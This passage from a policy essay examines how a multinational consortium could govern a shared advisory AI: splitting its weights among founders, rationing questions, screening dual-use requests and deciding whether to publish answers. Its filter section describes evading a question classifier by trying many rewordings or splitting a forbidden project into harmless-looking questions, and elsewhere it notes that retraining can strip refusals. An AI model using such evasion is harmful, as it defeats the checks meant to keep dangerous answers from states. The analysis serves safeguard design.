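Under the third remedy, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds, or six founders. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible". Storing the weights this way is feasible with secret sharing, although in practice the project would encrypt the weights with a short key and divide only the key.

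A smaller case with three founders, any two of whom can recover the key, shows how the method works. Suppose the key is 7. The project picks a random line that has height 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each founder one point on it:

| Founder | Share of the key |
|---|---|
| A | x = 1, y = 10 |
| B | x = 2, y = 13 |
| C | x = 3, y = 16 |

Any two founders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. A single founder can draw a line through its point to any height, so it learns nothing about the key. Real systems make this exactly true by using arithmetic with a fixed range of whole numbers. To require six of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

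This would prevent the United States from running the encrypted files with only its own share. It would need five partners, so any four founders could block it by refusing. The other eight could also unlock the weights without the United States, which has a veto over major decisions in MacAskill's draft but no special share of the key. The United States would probably ask for a key that required its share. If the others agreed, it could again cut them off by withholding that share.

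The protection is weakest while the system is working. To answer a question, the chips have to use the weights, which normally means decrypting them inside the machine. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory and prove to outsiders which program they are running. But in 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from such processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Their attack, called TEE.fail, required physical access, which a host state would have. Cryptographers can also compute on data without decrypting it in one place, but for large models this is still far too slow for ordinary use.

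The founders would have to choose how long each approval lasts. If six governments had to approve every question, urgent work would wait for the slowest of them. A monthly approval would keep the system fast but give a host up to a month to copy the weights from the running machines. A daily approval might be a reasonable compromise, with automatic renewal unless four founders objected. The founders would also need secure backups of their shares, because losing four shares would make the weights unusable.

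Even a perfect lock could come too late, because the weights exist in usable form during training, and the companies doing the training would probably be American. A government that copied the weights before control was divided would not need anyone's share afterwards, and the engineers would still know how to build another model. To make an early copy harder, the founders could place their own security staff at the training site from the first day and require several of them to approve any large transfer of data. That would slow the engineers down and give more people a chance to steal the weights, so the United States could fairly object on security grounds to the staff meant to watch it.

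## Sharing out a limited number of questions

Once the members have agreed where to put the machines and who holds the keys, they will still want to ask more hard questions than the system can answer. Easy questions would probably be cheap enough to sell by usage, as companies do now, but a hard question might occupy thousands of chips for days. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours a year. If each hard question needed 10,000 chips for about 3.65 days, answering 1,000 of them would use the cluster's full capacity for the year.

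People also have to check the answers. A computer can verify a formal proof, but no program can confirm that a vaccine is safe or that a plan for a power grid will work. If three experts spent two weeks on each answer, 1,000 answers would keep about 130 experts busy for a year, and more chips would not make their work faster. A charter should therefore ration chip-hours and checkers' hours as well as questions, or members will pack ten questions into one.

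Astronomers have long shared scarce instruments through allocation committees, which decide who may use an instrument and for how long. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs this process for the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes. Scientists requested 138,460 hours for Webb's next year of observing, about 18 times the 7,700 available, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. *HST Cycle 34* (Hamanowicz, 2026) reported that demand for Hubble this spring was about 7.5 times the supply.

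### From the call to the award

Webb's last completed round began with a call for proposals in August 2025. Scientists sent in 2,930 proposals, and staff disqualified 75, mostly for breaking rules on length, formatting or anonymity. Panels graded the rest, the institute's director approved 254 in March 2026, and observing started in July, eleven months after the call (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*).

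STScI's *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated* explains that five experts grade each ordinary proposal to use the Webb telescope. They give equal weight to its value within its own specialty, its value to other fields, and whether it needs Webb and could work. For many of the larger requests, a panel then meets to discuss and regrade roughly the top third. Each panel gets hours in proportion to the demand it faces and recommends proposals in order of rank until the hours run out. Proposals that only analyse old data use no telescope time, but they must still rank above the same cutoff because they use other resources. A consortium could apply the same rule to questions that take little computing but are slow to check.

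Webb's engineers review the technical details only after the panels have chosen. An advisory AI would need this check earlier, because a badly framed question could waste days of computing. INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, allocates up to 60% of the time on some of the country's largest research supercomputers. While some reviewers judge the science, specialists assess whether the applicant's software can use the machine. A consortium's engineers could estimate how much computing each question would need, turn away questions that a commercial model could answer, and look for series of small questions that add up to a large one.

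Some questions can't wait eleven months. Webb's director can hold back up to 10% of the telescope's time for requests made at any point in the year, according to STScI's *JWST Director's Discretionary Time*, and applicants must show that the work is scientifically urgent. ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile that several regions share, sets aside up to 5%. An eight-member committee with seats for each region advises its director, according to the Joint ALMA Observatory's *ALMA Director's Discretionary Time Proposals* (2025). A reserve like this is also where a strong member can most easily ask the director for favours.

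Webb has a second way of handling emergencies that leaves less to one person's discretion. Its panels approve some observations in advance, to be made only if a particular event happens. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) lists one for an asteroid that threatens the Earth. A consortium could likewise approve questions about a new epidemic years before it broke out, when no member knew which country would need the answers first.

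### National shares

Europe and North America each have a fixed 33.75% share of time on the ALMA telescope, East Asia has 22.5% and Chile has 10%. All of them give some time to a pool for applicants from other countries. In June 2026 European astronomers requested 10.2 hours for every hour available to them, while Chileans requested 5.2, according to the Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026). A European proposal can therefore be rejected while a Chilean one that reviewers ranked lower is accepted. Fixed shares have this drawback whenever demand differs between members, but they also mean that smaller partners don't have to outcompete larger ones for time.

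Webb's partners instead have guaranteed minimum shares of observing time, averaged over the telescope's lifetime. European Space Agency (ESA) countries must receive at least 15% and Canada at least 5%. According to STScI's *JWST Key Policies*, ordinary selection on merit has been enough to meet both minimums. In the last round, ESA countries won 26.5% of the hours and Canada 5.6%.

The averaging period would matter much more for an advisory AI than for a telescope. Canada's nominal share of North America's ALMA time is about 7%, and over all rounds it has received 6.9%. But it won only 1.8% in one recent round and 13.9% in the next, according to the Canadian Astronomical Society's report *ALMA Matters*. An astronomer can make up for a bad year later, but a state that got almost no answers in the system's first year might never catch up with the others. Each state's minimum should therefore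 apply every year or even every quarter.

At EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, the EU's share of the time on each machine matches its share of the cost, and the countries that paid the rest use the remaining time. This rule is easy to defend to finance ministries, but it gives the most time to the members that could most easily have bought their own machine.

### How often two panels would agree

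A member whose question loses will want to know whether the panel judged it fairly. Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, studied about 15,000 proposals to the European Southern Observatory (ESO), an intergovernmental organisation with telescopes in Chile. When one referee placed a proposal in the top quarter, another referee on the same panel did so only about a third of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Using a statistical model, Patat estimated that two separate panels of six, before any discussion, would agree on about 55% of the proposals in their top quarter but only about 33% of those in each middle quarter.

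A direct test gave similar results. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same 166 papers. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

Discussion helps, though perhaps less than panellists think. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, analysed more than 20,000 proposals. Two reviewers working alone put a pair of proposals in the same order 56% to 57% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. After a panel meeting, the figure was 63% to 71%. But panellists who confer may agree on a ranking that a different panel would not have reached.

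The gap between Patat's single referees and six-person panels suggests that adding reviewers is a more reliable remedy. A consortium could send close cases to a second panel. It should also expect noise to hide favouritism. If the strongest member's question narrowly beats a small member's, nobody can tell from that one decision whether the panel was biased. An auditor would need hundreds of decisions to find a pattern.

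In Webb's published results, seven of the 28 proposals that panellists submitted to panels they sat on succeeded (25%), compared with 18 of the 215 they sent to other panels (8%). The lower rate was about the same as everyone else's. With only 28 cases, the difference could be luck, or it could reflect the kinds of proposals involved. A consortium could avoid this doubt by sending each question to a panel with no members from the country that asked it.

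### Hiding the applicants' names

For years, men's proposals to use the Hubble Space Telescope succeeded more often than women's, even after the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) made the proposal leaders' names less prominent, according to its *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019) reports success rates of 23% for men and 19% for women from 2001 to 2012. In 2018 STScI adopted dual-anonymous review for Hubble, in which applicants and reviewers don't learn each other's names until the review is over. That year, the success rate was 8.7% for women and 8.0% for men.

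But that round was unusually narrow, and men were ahead again in the next three, according to *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024). A 2020 study by Johnson and Kirk, summarised in *Gender Systematics in the NRAO Proposal Review System* (2021), provides better evidence. They found that male reviewers had ranked women's proposals below men's before the change but not after it.

Newcomers seem to have gained more from anonymous review than women did. *ESA Science Programme Missions* cites a rise in early-career scientists' success rate from about 5% to about 30%. ESA has cautioned that some of this rise may reflect a change in applicants' behaviour rather than reviewers'. When reviewers could see names, teams had a reason to put their most famous member in charge, and anonymity removed it. At ALMA, the most experienced applicants also lost much of their advantage, starting when the observatory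 stopped identifying the team leader to reviewers.

Anonymity would protect a consortium's applicants less well, because a question can identify the country behind it. Reviewers would know who was asking about flood defences in the Mekong delta, for example, though they could not guess who wanted a better battery. Anonymity would still be useful for questions in medicine, mathematics and engineering, where staff might otherwise favour a powerful member without being asked.

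### Letting applicants judge one another

By 2019 ALMA needed 158 reviewers on 25 panels, and many reviewers read about 100 proposals each. In 2021 it moved most proposals to distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. Each team names one member to rank ten other proposals from best to worst and comment on them. Software matches proposals to reviewers' expertise and makes sure each proposal gets ten reviews. If a reviewer doesn't finish, the observatory rejects that reviewer's own proposal.

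About 1,100 people now share the work. Carpenter and Corvillón found that these reviewers disagree with one another about as much as the old panellists did before meeting, and that the top proposals cover as wide a range of subjects as before. Because ALMA began hiding names at the same time, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new method. Reviewers who rated one another's comments judged 10% of them poor, and students' comments scored as well as professors'. A proposal that receives ten comments therefore has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one poor one.

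Other observatories have been more cautious. The Gemini Observatory uses a similar method for requests that need a quick decision, and ESO uses one for smaller programmes. In ESO's surveys, applicants often found the individual reviews more helpful than a panel's joint report, and rated only about 12% of them unhelpful. After ALMA's own pilot, 31% of the applicants surveyed thought the comments were better than a panel's and 35% thought they were worse.

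Applicants might rank strong rivals last. At ALMA this would achieve little, because moving a proposal from first to tenth changes its average rank by 0.9 places, and the dishonest reviewer gains only if that proposal was competing for the last available hours. But it is difficult to detect. About 26% of ALMA proposals receive both a first and a last place from different reviewers, so a hostile ranking looks like ordinary disagreement.

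The organisers can guard against sabotage by discarding each proposal's highest and lowest rank, which removes most of one saboteur's influence. They can also split applicants into two groups with separate pools of time and have each group rank only the other's proposals, so that no ranking affects the reviewer's own chances. The astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari, who proposed distributed review in 2009, wanted to reward applicants whose rankings came close to the consensus. This discourages sabotage but also gives reviewers a reason to guess what others will think, which is bad for unusual ideas.

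These safeguards are designed for applicants who mainly want to win. A state may care just as much about denying its rival an answer, and would then rank the rival last even if this didn't help its own question. With five members instead of a thousand teams, the state would also face the same rival in every round.

### Drawing lots

If panels can't reliably separate the proposals near the cut-off, they could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers accept the clearly best proposals, reject the weak ones and draw lots among the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation has used lots to decide between closely matched grant applications since 2021, and the British Academy began doing so for small grants a year later. A consortium with 100 places and 400 proposals might accept 60 outright and draw the other 40 from the next 100.

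A lottery saves reviewers from arguing over differences they can't measure. It is also hard to influence by lobbying, because the winner is chosen at random. The members could run the draw without trusting the staff. Each member would submit a sealed number from 0 to 99, and the staff would then open all the numbers, add them up and take the last two digits of the total as the winning entry. If the total were 217, entry 17 would win. The result would be unpredictable as long as at least one member chose its number at random and no member could withdraw after seeing the others' numbers.

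The main objection to a lottery is that it favors whoever submits the most entries. AI has made proposals much easier to write, and Webb received 3,639 this autumn, 24% more than a year earlier. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warned applicants that the process "is not a lottery" and said that, anecdotally, those who submitted the most proposals had none accepted. A consortium that drew lots would have to limit each member's entries and reject near-copies. It should also keep urgent questions, such as those about an epidemic, out of the draw, since nobody would accept leaving them to chance.

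### One thousand questions among five members

Suppose a consortium can answer 1,000 deep questions a year, and members A to E pay 52%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 3% of its costs. A's share equals the American stake in MacAskill's draft. For the merit column in the table, assume that a panel judging on quality alone would give the members 560, 230, 130, 60 and 20 questions, because A has the most researchers and writes the best proposals. The charter then guarantees each member at least 100. D needs another 40 and E another 80, so A, B and C give up 120 between them, in proportion to the number each has above 100.

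| Member | Share of costs | Questions by contribution | Questions by equal share | Questions by merit, with a minimum of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 520 | 200 | 471 |
| B | 20% | 200 | 200 | 205 |
| C | 15% | 150 | 200 | 124 |
| D | 10% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| E | 3% | 30 | 200 | 100 |

Under allocation by contribution, everybody pays the same price per question, but A gets more answers than all the others together. E gets one about every 12 days. A could also increase its share by paying more, and the others might be unable to match it.

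In theory, equal shares protect E best. But with a budget of $1 billion, A would pay $2.6 million per question and E $150,000. A might refuse to join on those terms, or it might use aid to buy E's questions, as the evidence from the Security Council suggests. Even if selling questions were banned, E could still ask what A wanted to know and pass on the answer.

Merit with a minimum is the best of the three for scientific questions. The consortium would give up 120 questions that the panel thought better than their replacements, but D and E would have a reason to stay. A would still get nearly half the answers, because judging on merit favours countries that already have strong universities. Americans led 57% of the proposals in Webb's last round and 60% of the successful ones. A ceiling of 400 per member would move another 71 questions from A to the others. Setting aside a tenth of the total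 for emergencies, as Webb may do, would reduce every figure in the table by about a tenth.

### Where the comparison with telescopes fails

An allocation committee has to read proposals, and a state's proposals would reveal its intentions. The Webb telescope programme publishes the titles, summaries and targets of the proposals it accepts, which does astronomers little harm. But a government that asked how long its ports could operate under blockade would show the committee what it feared, and perhaps what it planned, even if the committee rejected the question.

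The panel would also include the people from whom it most wanted to keep information. Observatories exclude reviewers with a conflict of interest and can usually find enough other astronomers to replace them. But every member of a five-state consortium might have an interest in a strategic question. Reviewers from countries outside the consortium would be less partial, but their governments might want the information too.

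The charter could let each member ask a few questions without explaining them to a panel. Engineers would see only how much computing each question needed, and any ban on dangerous subjects would require a separate check. If each member had 20 such questions, 100 in all, the panel would still allocate the other 900. But nobody could judge whether the private questions deserved their place, and they might well be the most consequential of the year.

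Counting questions is misleading for the same reason. A guarantee of 100 answers about crops and bridges would be poor compensation if A used one of its 471 questions to learn how to build a better system alone. The order also matters, because the first member to ask about a rival's weakness could act before the rival had its turn. Drawing lots for the order each month would be fairer than letting the largest contributor go first, but it wouldn't make the answers less dangerous.

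Astronomers compete for discoveries and careers, and those who lose can apply again the following year. They very rarely compete for military advantage. None of them has their own Webb telescope, but a member with a private copy of the advisory AI would not be limited by a ration.

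## Deciding which questions are allowed

A ration limits how many questions a member may ask, but not their subject. The obvious limit on subject is a civilian-only rule, under which the advisory AI would help with medicine, farming and industry but not with war. Members would then not have to argue over who gets the military answers, but the rule would disadvantage some of them more than others. The strongest member could put its military questions to its own system, while a small state that wanted to know how to defend its border would have no other system to ask.

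The rule is also hard to define because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader, who worked for a civilian company, was looking for better insecticides when he discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. The German army got a chemical weapon from his work.

### Four tests and six questions

The drafters could sort questions by subject, who is asking, the asker's stated purpose, or the likely consequence of the answer. Export-control law already uses versions of the first three. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, governments control dual-use goods and technology because an item is on a list or because of a particular end use or end user.

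Suppose that six questions arrive on the same day:

1. An army medical institute asks for a vaccine against a new strain of influenza, for use in public clinics.
2. A defence ministry asks how to halve the weight of a battery, for soldiers' radios.
3. A civilian space agency asks where a neighbour's spy satellite will be next week, to avoid a collision.
4. A central bank asks how someone could break the cipher that protects its payments, to find out whether it needs a new one.
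5. A farming institute asks which wheat genes resist a fungal disease, to breed hardier wheat.
6. A finance ministry asks which import a rival's economy could least do without, to plan its own trade.

Under the subject test, the consortium refuses questions about weapons, military equipment or codebreaking. Under the asker test, it refuses questions from armed forces and defence ministries, and under the purpose test, questions with a stated military aim. Under the consequence test, it refuses to provide any answer that would probably give one state a new way to harm another.

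| Question | Subject | Asker | Stated purpose | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Battery | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Satellite orbit | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Cipher | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Crop disease | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Rival's economy | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

Only the wheat question passes all four tests, but every question passes at least two. The system would answer one of the six questions if the charter required a question to pass all four tests, and all six if passing any one were enough.

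The subject test is the easiest to apply, but it lets through what may be the most hostile of the six questions, because economics is a civilian subject. The asker test is easy to get around, because a defence ministry can hand its question to a university. It also blocks harmless questions, since armies run hospitals and navies rescue people at sea. The purpose test depends on what the asker chooses to write, so it stops the battery question only because the ministry was honest about the radios.

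The consequence test comes closest to the reason for having a rule, but it is by far the hardest to apply. The table lists the satellite question as allowed because amateur observers already publish the orbits of many spy satellites, but a question about the satellite's future manoeuvres might deserve a different verdict. The vaccine question is safe to allow if every member gets the vaccine. If only one army were immune, that army would have less to fear from spreading the disease. Reviewers could judge the consequences better after seeing the answer, but they would then know the answer themselves.

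### What "peaceful" has meant in practice

The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further "any military purpose". India made similar promises to Canada and the United States in the 1950s, when Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it. On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

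This was less absurd than it sounds now. The United States had experimented with nuclear explosions for excavation and gas production, and the Soviet Union was still doing so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not joined, provided for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions with its members. The promises did not define "peaceful", so India used its own definition. Raja Ramanna, who had directed the work, admitted in 1997 that the device was a bomb.

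Supplier countries responded by asking buyers to rule out any nuclear explosives, whatever their purpose. An advisory AI's charter could likewise rule out a short list of answers, such as designs for nuclear explosives or for germs more dangerous than natural ones. A member could not get these answers by claiming good intentions. The list would have to stay short, because most other answers are more often useful to civilians.

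The European Space Agency's 1975 convention limits the agency to "exclusively peaceful purposes". The agency has come to read this as ruling out aggression but not all military use, a common reading in space law. It helped develop the Galileo navigation satellites, which carry an encrypted signal that armed forces may use. In November 2025 its member states agreed to fund European Resilience from Space, a programme for both civilian and military users, without changing the convention's wording. Under a clause read this way, an advisory AI could help a member plan its air defences, but the members would argue about which plans were defensive.

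CERN's convention is stricter. It says the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", as quoted by SIPRI. The clause has lasted about seventy years, but particle physics gave members few reasons to break it. It also covers only CERN's own work, not what others do with the results. CERN produced the World Wide Web, which armies now use. A consortium that copied the clause could keep its own staff out of military projects, but a member's military could still use an answer about batteries to build a better drone.

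### Judging purpose by type and quantity

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar rule for germs and toxins. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers a new poison from the day someone invents it, whereas governments would have to keep amending a list of banned chemicals. Checking quantities also makes false claims easier to spot. For example, a waterworks has good reason to hold tonnes of chlorine, but a laboratory couldn't plausibly claim that it needed a tonne of ricin for cancer research.

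An answer can't be weighed, so the consortium would need another measure, perhaps the level of detail. A health ministry planning hospital beds needs to know how fast a disease will spread, but not which genetic changes would make it spread faster. A transport ministry may need to know that a bridge is weak, but not how to bring it down. The charter could limit each answer to the detail needed for the asker's stated purpose, which would make lying about that purpose less useful.

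Someone would still have to check that members tell the truth about who is asking and why. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union built a vast germ-weapons programme after signing it. Part of the work took place inside Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. A member willing to use a similar front could pass the asker and purpose tests for years.

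### The European Union's civil-only clause

The EU's research programme is a closer precedent, because its staff have had to apply a civilian-only rule to large numbers of written proposals. Under the programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, a project's objective determined whether it was civilian, regardless of its participants or subject, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on "exclusive focus on civil applications"*. Defence research institutes from Britain, Sweden and Norway had taken part in the previous programme, and some projects had dealt with explosives. Researchers could develop dual-use technology as long as civilian applications were their only motive.

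The current programme, Horizon Europe, kept this approach. The European Commission's *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021) explains that applicants confirm that their work has an exclusively civilian focus, reviewers check the claim, and officials can check again while the project is running. The Commission deals with consequences separately. Its guidance on *Potential misuse of research* (2021) warns that well-intentioned research can still harm people or the security of states. A consortium would probably need both kinds of review too, since an honest statement of purpose does not rule out a result like Schrader's.

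The civilian-only rule began to weaken after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and civilian drones and satellite links became military equipment. In December 2025 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) made two exceptions, both for start-ups and other small companies. One fund may support technology with potential military uses if the project also advances a civilian use. A second scheme, for companies ready to expand, may fund critical defence technology outright. It opened in June with €100 million and offers up to €30 million per company, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026).

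Once military purposes were acceptable, the identity of the applicant mattered more. The defence scheme is open only to companies in the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries, and a company under other foreign control needs guarantees approved by its home government. A consortium that began to answer military questions might likewise start asking which members it trusted. René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament, warned in an interview with Science|Business that dual-use projects could bring secrecy and limits on foreign researchers.

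The 2025 exceptions apply only within the current EU budget, which ends in 2027, but governments already want to go further. In June 2026 they agreed on a position for the next programme that would make "dual-use by design" a general principle. Researchers would consider military applications from the start throughout the programme, not only in specially labelled parts. The European University Association would prefer clearly identified calls with strong safeguards, and it opposes purely defence projects, though governments did accept a spending cap on those (EUA, 2026). *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee adopted its own position in November, but that negotiations have not begun. *Europe's dual-use challenge* (European Science-Media Hub, 2026) reports that a study for the Parliament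 also recommends giving dual-use technology priority.

European governments may well be right to change the rule, given the war on their border. But members of an AI consortium should expect the same pressure to change their own rule the first time one of them feels threatened, and the strongest member would have the most influence over the replacement. A charter could allow wartime exceptions that expire after a few months unless a double majority renews them.

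A limit that an institution sets for itself can be even weaker. Most German universities have civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. According to SIPRI, a court case in Bavaria ended in March 2026 with a ruling that the state could prohibit these clauses, although it could not force universities to work with the military. A host state might similarly use its own law to override a promise by the consortium's staff. The civilian-only rule would be safer in the treaty itself, because a host that overrode it would at least be in open breach.

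### What a filter would catch

A consortium might answer 1,000 deep questions in a year, few enough for people to read them all. There would be too many easier questions for people to read, so software would have to decide which of those needed further review.

Suppose members send a million questions, of which 1,000 are military. A filter catches 95% of the military questions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

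| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Let through | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About one in 54 alarms is real. If each alarm took half an hour to review, the work would keep about 15 people busy all year. They would spend nearly all their time clearing innocent questions, and might well start clearing questions without much thought.

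A higher catch rate would hardly help the reviewers, because even a perfect one would add only 50 real alarms. Fewer false alarms would help a great deal. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of civilian questions instead of 5%, there would be 999 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be real. Checking flagged questions with a second filter that had the same error rates could also reduce the number of alarms. If the two filters' mistakes were independent, about 900 real alarms and 2,500 false ones would remain, though nearly 50 more military questions would get through. In practice, the same ambiguous wording would probably cause errors in both filters.

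These figures also assume that nobody is trying to beat the filter. If each new wording of a military question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a member who tried 14 wordings would have a better than even chance of getting at least one past the filter. Reviewers could notice this if they looked at each member's alarms together, since thirteen rejected versions of one question are more suspicious than one. Even so, a patient member could divide a forbidden project into many questions that each look harmless.

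### The 2012 proposals for vetting questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested several ways to stop the holders of an oracle from using it to dominate everyone else. The holders could publish their questions in advance, require a nine-tenths vote, pledge not to ask for power over others, or have the oracle refuse disruptive questions.

Publishing a list of allowed questions before anyone switches the system on gives outsiders time to object, and any unlisted question later found in the log is clear evidence of a breach. A fixed list would suit a first trial of perhaps fifty questions about diseases, crops and mathematics. It would be much too rigid after that, because useful answers lead to new questions and nobody can list next year's epidemic in advance. A published question can also reveal a weakness. If the list included the central bank's question about its cipher, thieves would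 know to look for flaws in it.

The effect of a nine-tenths vote depends on how many members there are and how their votes count. With nine members and one vote each, eight votes are 89%, so the rule would require unanimity. If each member independently approved 98% of the questions, about 83% would pass, but if each approved 90%, about 39% would. If votes were weighted by money, any member holding more than a tenth of the votes could block a question alone.

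Requiring a nine-tenths vote on each question would protect small members from an openly hostile question by the strongest one. But it would also let the strongest member veto every question about how to resist it, such as how a neighbour might manage without its gas. Voting on each question would be too slow for most requests anyway. A nine-tenths vote makes more sense for removing a subject from the short list of forbidden answers, because a mistake there could do great harm and delay does little.

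The pledge would be the easiest of the four to set up and the easiest to evade. Almost any valuable answer gives somebody power over somebody else. A much better battery would weaken countries that depend on selling oil, even if its inventors only wanted cheaper cars. A government that asked how to win a trade dispute could say it was protecting its own workers. The Indian test shows the risk of letting a state interpret its own promise, so a tribunal or panel without the asking state would have to decide what the pledge meant. The pledge might still help, because an engineer who reported a suspicious question could cite a written rule.

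Asking the system to refuse disruptive questions is the most promising of these ideas for handling large numbers of questions, but it also needs the most trust. A superintelligent system could probably foresee the effects of an answer better than any panel, and it could compare a new question with everything the same member had asked before. But "disruptive" is hard to define, since even a cure for malaria or cheap electricity would disrupt a great deal. If the strongest member's engineers wrote the definition, they could make the system refuse other countries' questions more readily than their own. Anyone with a private copy of the weights could also retrain the model until it stopped refusing.

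A safer version would have people decide which questions to refuse. The system would estimate how likely an answer was to help one state coerce another, much as the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would check an agent's actions. The members would set the risk level at which a question went to a panel that included no one from the country asking it.

Refusals can give information away too. If the system answered "no" when asked whether a secure cipher could be broken, but refused to answer when the cipher was not secure, the asker could infer from a refusal that the cipher could be broken. The consortium could avoid this by refusing every question about breaking a cipher in current use before the system worked on the question. The central bank would then not learn whether its payments were safe, unless the charter let it hand the problem to a panel that would arrange a replacement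 cipher whether or not the current one was secure.

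## Publishing answers or keeping them confidential

Once the system has answered a permitted question, somebody must decide who may read the answer. The charter could require the consortium to publish every answer, or to give each answer only to the member that asked.

Publishing answers would remove most of the asker's private advantage, because the other members would read them at the same time. It would also let outsiders check the answers. If the host's engineers had tampered with the system so that it gave other members worse designs, an independent laboratory might find the fault. But if an answer contained a recipe for a dangerous germ, publishing it would give the recipe to anyone with an internet connection. Publication would also deter sensitive questions. A health ministry that suspected an outbreak might not ask about it if its trading partners would read the answer.

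If answers were kept confidential, a central bank could ask about a failing bank without starting a run on it, and fewer people would see a dangerous answer. But members could not find out what their rivals had learned, and might assume the worst. A small state might refuse to help pay for a machine that its neighbour could secretly consult on how to defeat it.

### A game with two members

Suppose a secret answer benefits the member that asks by 5 and harms its rival by 4, while a published one benefits each by 2. A second kind of answer has the same effects when secret but harms each member by 6 when published, because terrorists can read it too.

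| Answer | Asker | Rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, secret | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Useful, published | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous, secret | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Dangerous, published | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A member that is equally likely to be the asker or the rival should want the consortium to publish useful answers, since its expected payoff is 2 if they are published and 0.5 if they are kept secret. But a member that already holds a useful answer gains 3 by hiding it. The members therefore have to agree to publish before anyone asks a question, and the consortium has to release the answers itself.

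The threat of retaliation would help discourage members from hiding answers. If one member hid an answer and the other responded by hiding all of its own, both would lose an average of 1.5 on every later question, and the first to hide would be worse off after more than two later questions. The threat wouldn't deter a member whose answer gave it a permanent advantage.

Both members would rather keep dangerous answers secret than publish them. But the asker wants to keep useful answers secret too, so it has a reason to call every answer dangerous, and somebody else has to judge. If nobody could tell useful answers from dangerous ones, publishing everything would be better than publishing nothing only if fewer than about 19% of answers were dangerous. With 10% dangerous, publishing everything would average 1.2 per question, compared with 1.85 for publishing only the useful answers.

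These averages assume that the two members ask equally often. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions shared out by merit, the largest member, A, had 471 and the smallest, E, had 100. If only those two played this game, A would ask 82% of the questions. Secrecy would then give A an average of 3.4 and E an average of −2.4, so A would prefer secrecy even for useful answers. Any member that expected to ask more than two-thirds of the questions would have the same preference.

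A publication rule could also favour A if A had a private copy of the system. A could read E's published answers and ask the copy its own questions. Even if both asked equally often, A would average 3.5 on useful answers and E would average −1, which is worse for E than if both had kept everything secret. E should still prefer publication if it thinks the chance of such cheating is below one half.

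### How true information can do harm

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a forecast can benefit one person without benefiting society as a whole. In his example, identical people own claims to next year's corn, 200 units each if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. Someone who alone learns that the harvest will be good can trade his claims that pay only after a bad harvest for more that pay after a good one, increasing his corn from 200 units to 333. If everybody learns the news at once, prices change immediately and each person still ends up with 200 units.

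Publishing information can leave everyone worse off in expectation, a result called the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose two countries have 100 each, and a flood will cost one of them 60, with equal chances for each. If they agree to share the loss, both end up with 70. If the advisory AI publishes the name of the unlucky country before they sign, the other has no reason to sign, and they end up with 100 and 40. The average is still 70, but cautious countries prefer a certain 70 to an even chance of 100 or 40, so both would have paid in advance to stop the announcement.

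Hirshleifer notes that this conclusion changes if people can use the news to produce more. If the threatened country could cheaply build a wall that saved 40 of the 60, the two countries would end up with 100 and 80, and publication would be better for both. Timing also matters because news that arrives after people have insured themselves leaves the insurance in place. A consortium could therefore announce that it planned to ask for a flood forecast, give countries a few months to insure one another, and then ask.

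*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) covers a wider range of harms. It defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal germ is a data hazard. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable developer can work them out. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known methods is especially potent.

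An editor could remove a germ's genetic sequence from a published answer, but removing an idea is much harder. If the consortium announced that the system had found a cheap way to enrich uranium but withheld the method, every weapons programme would still learn that such a method existed.

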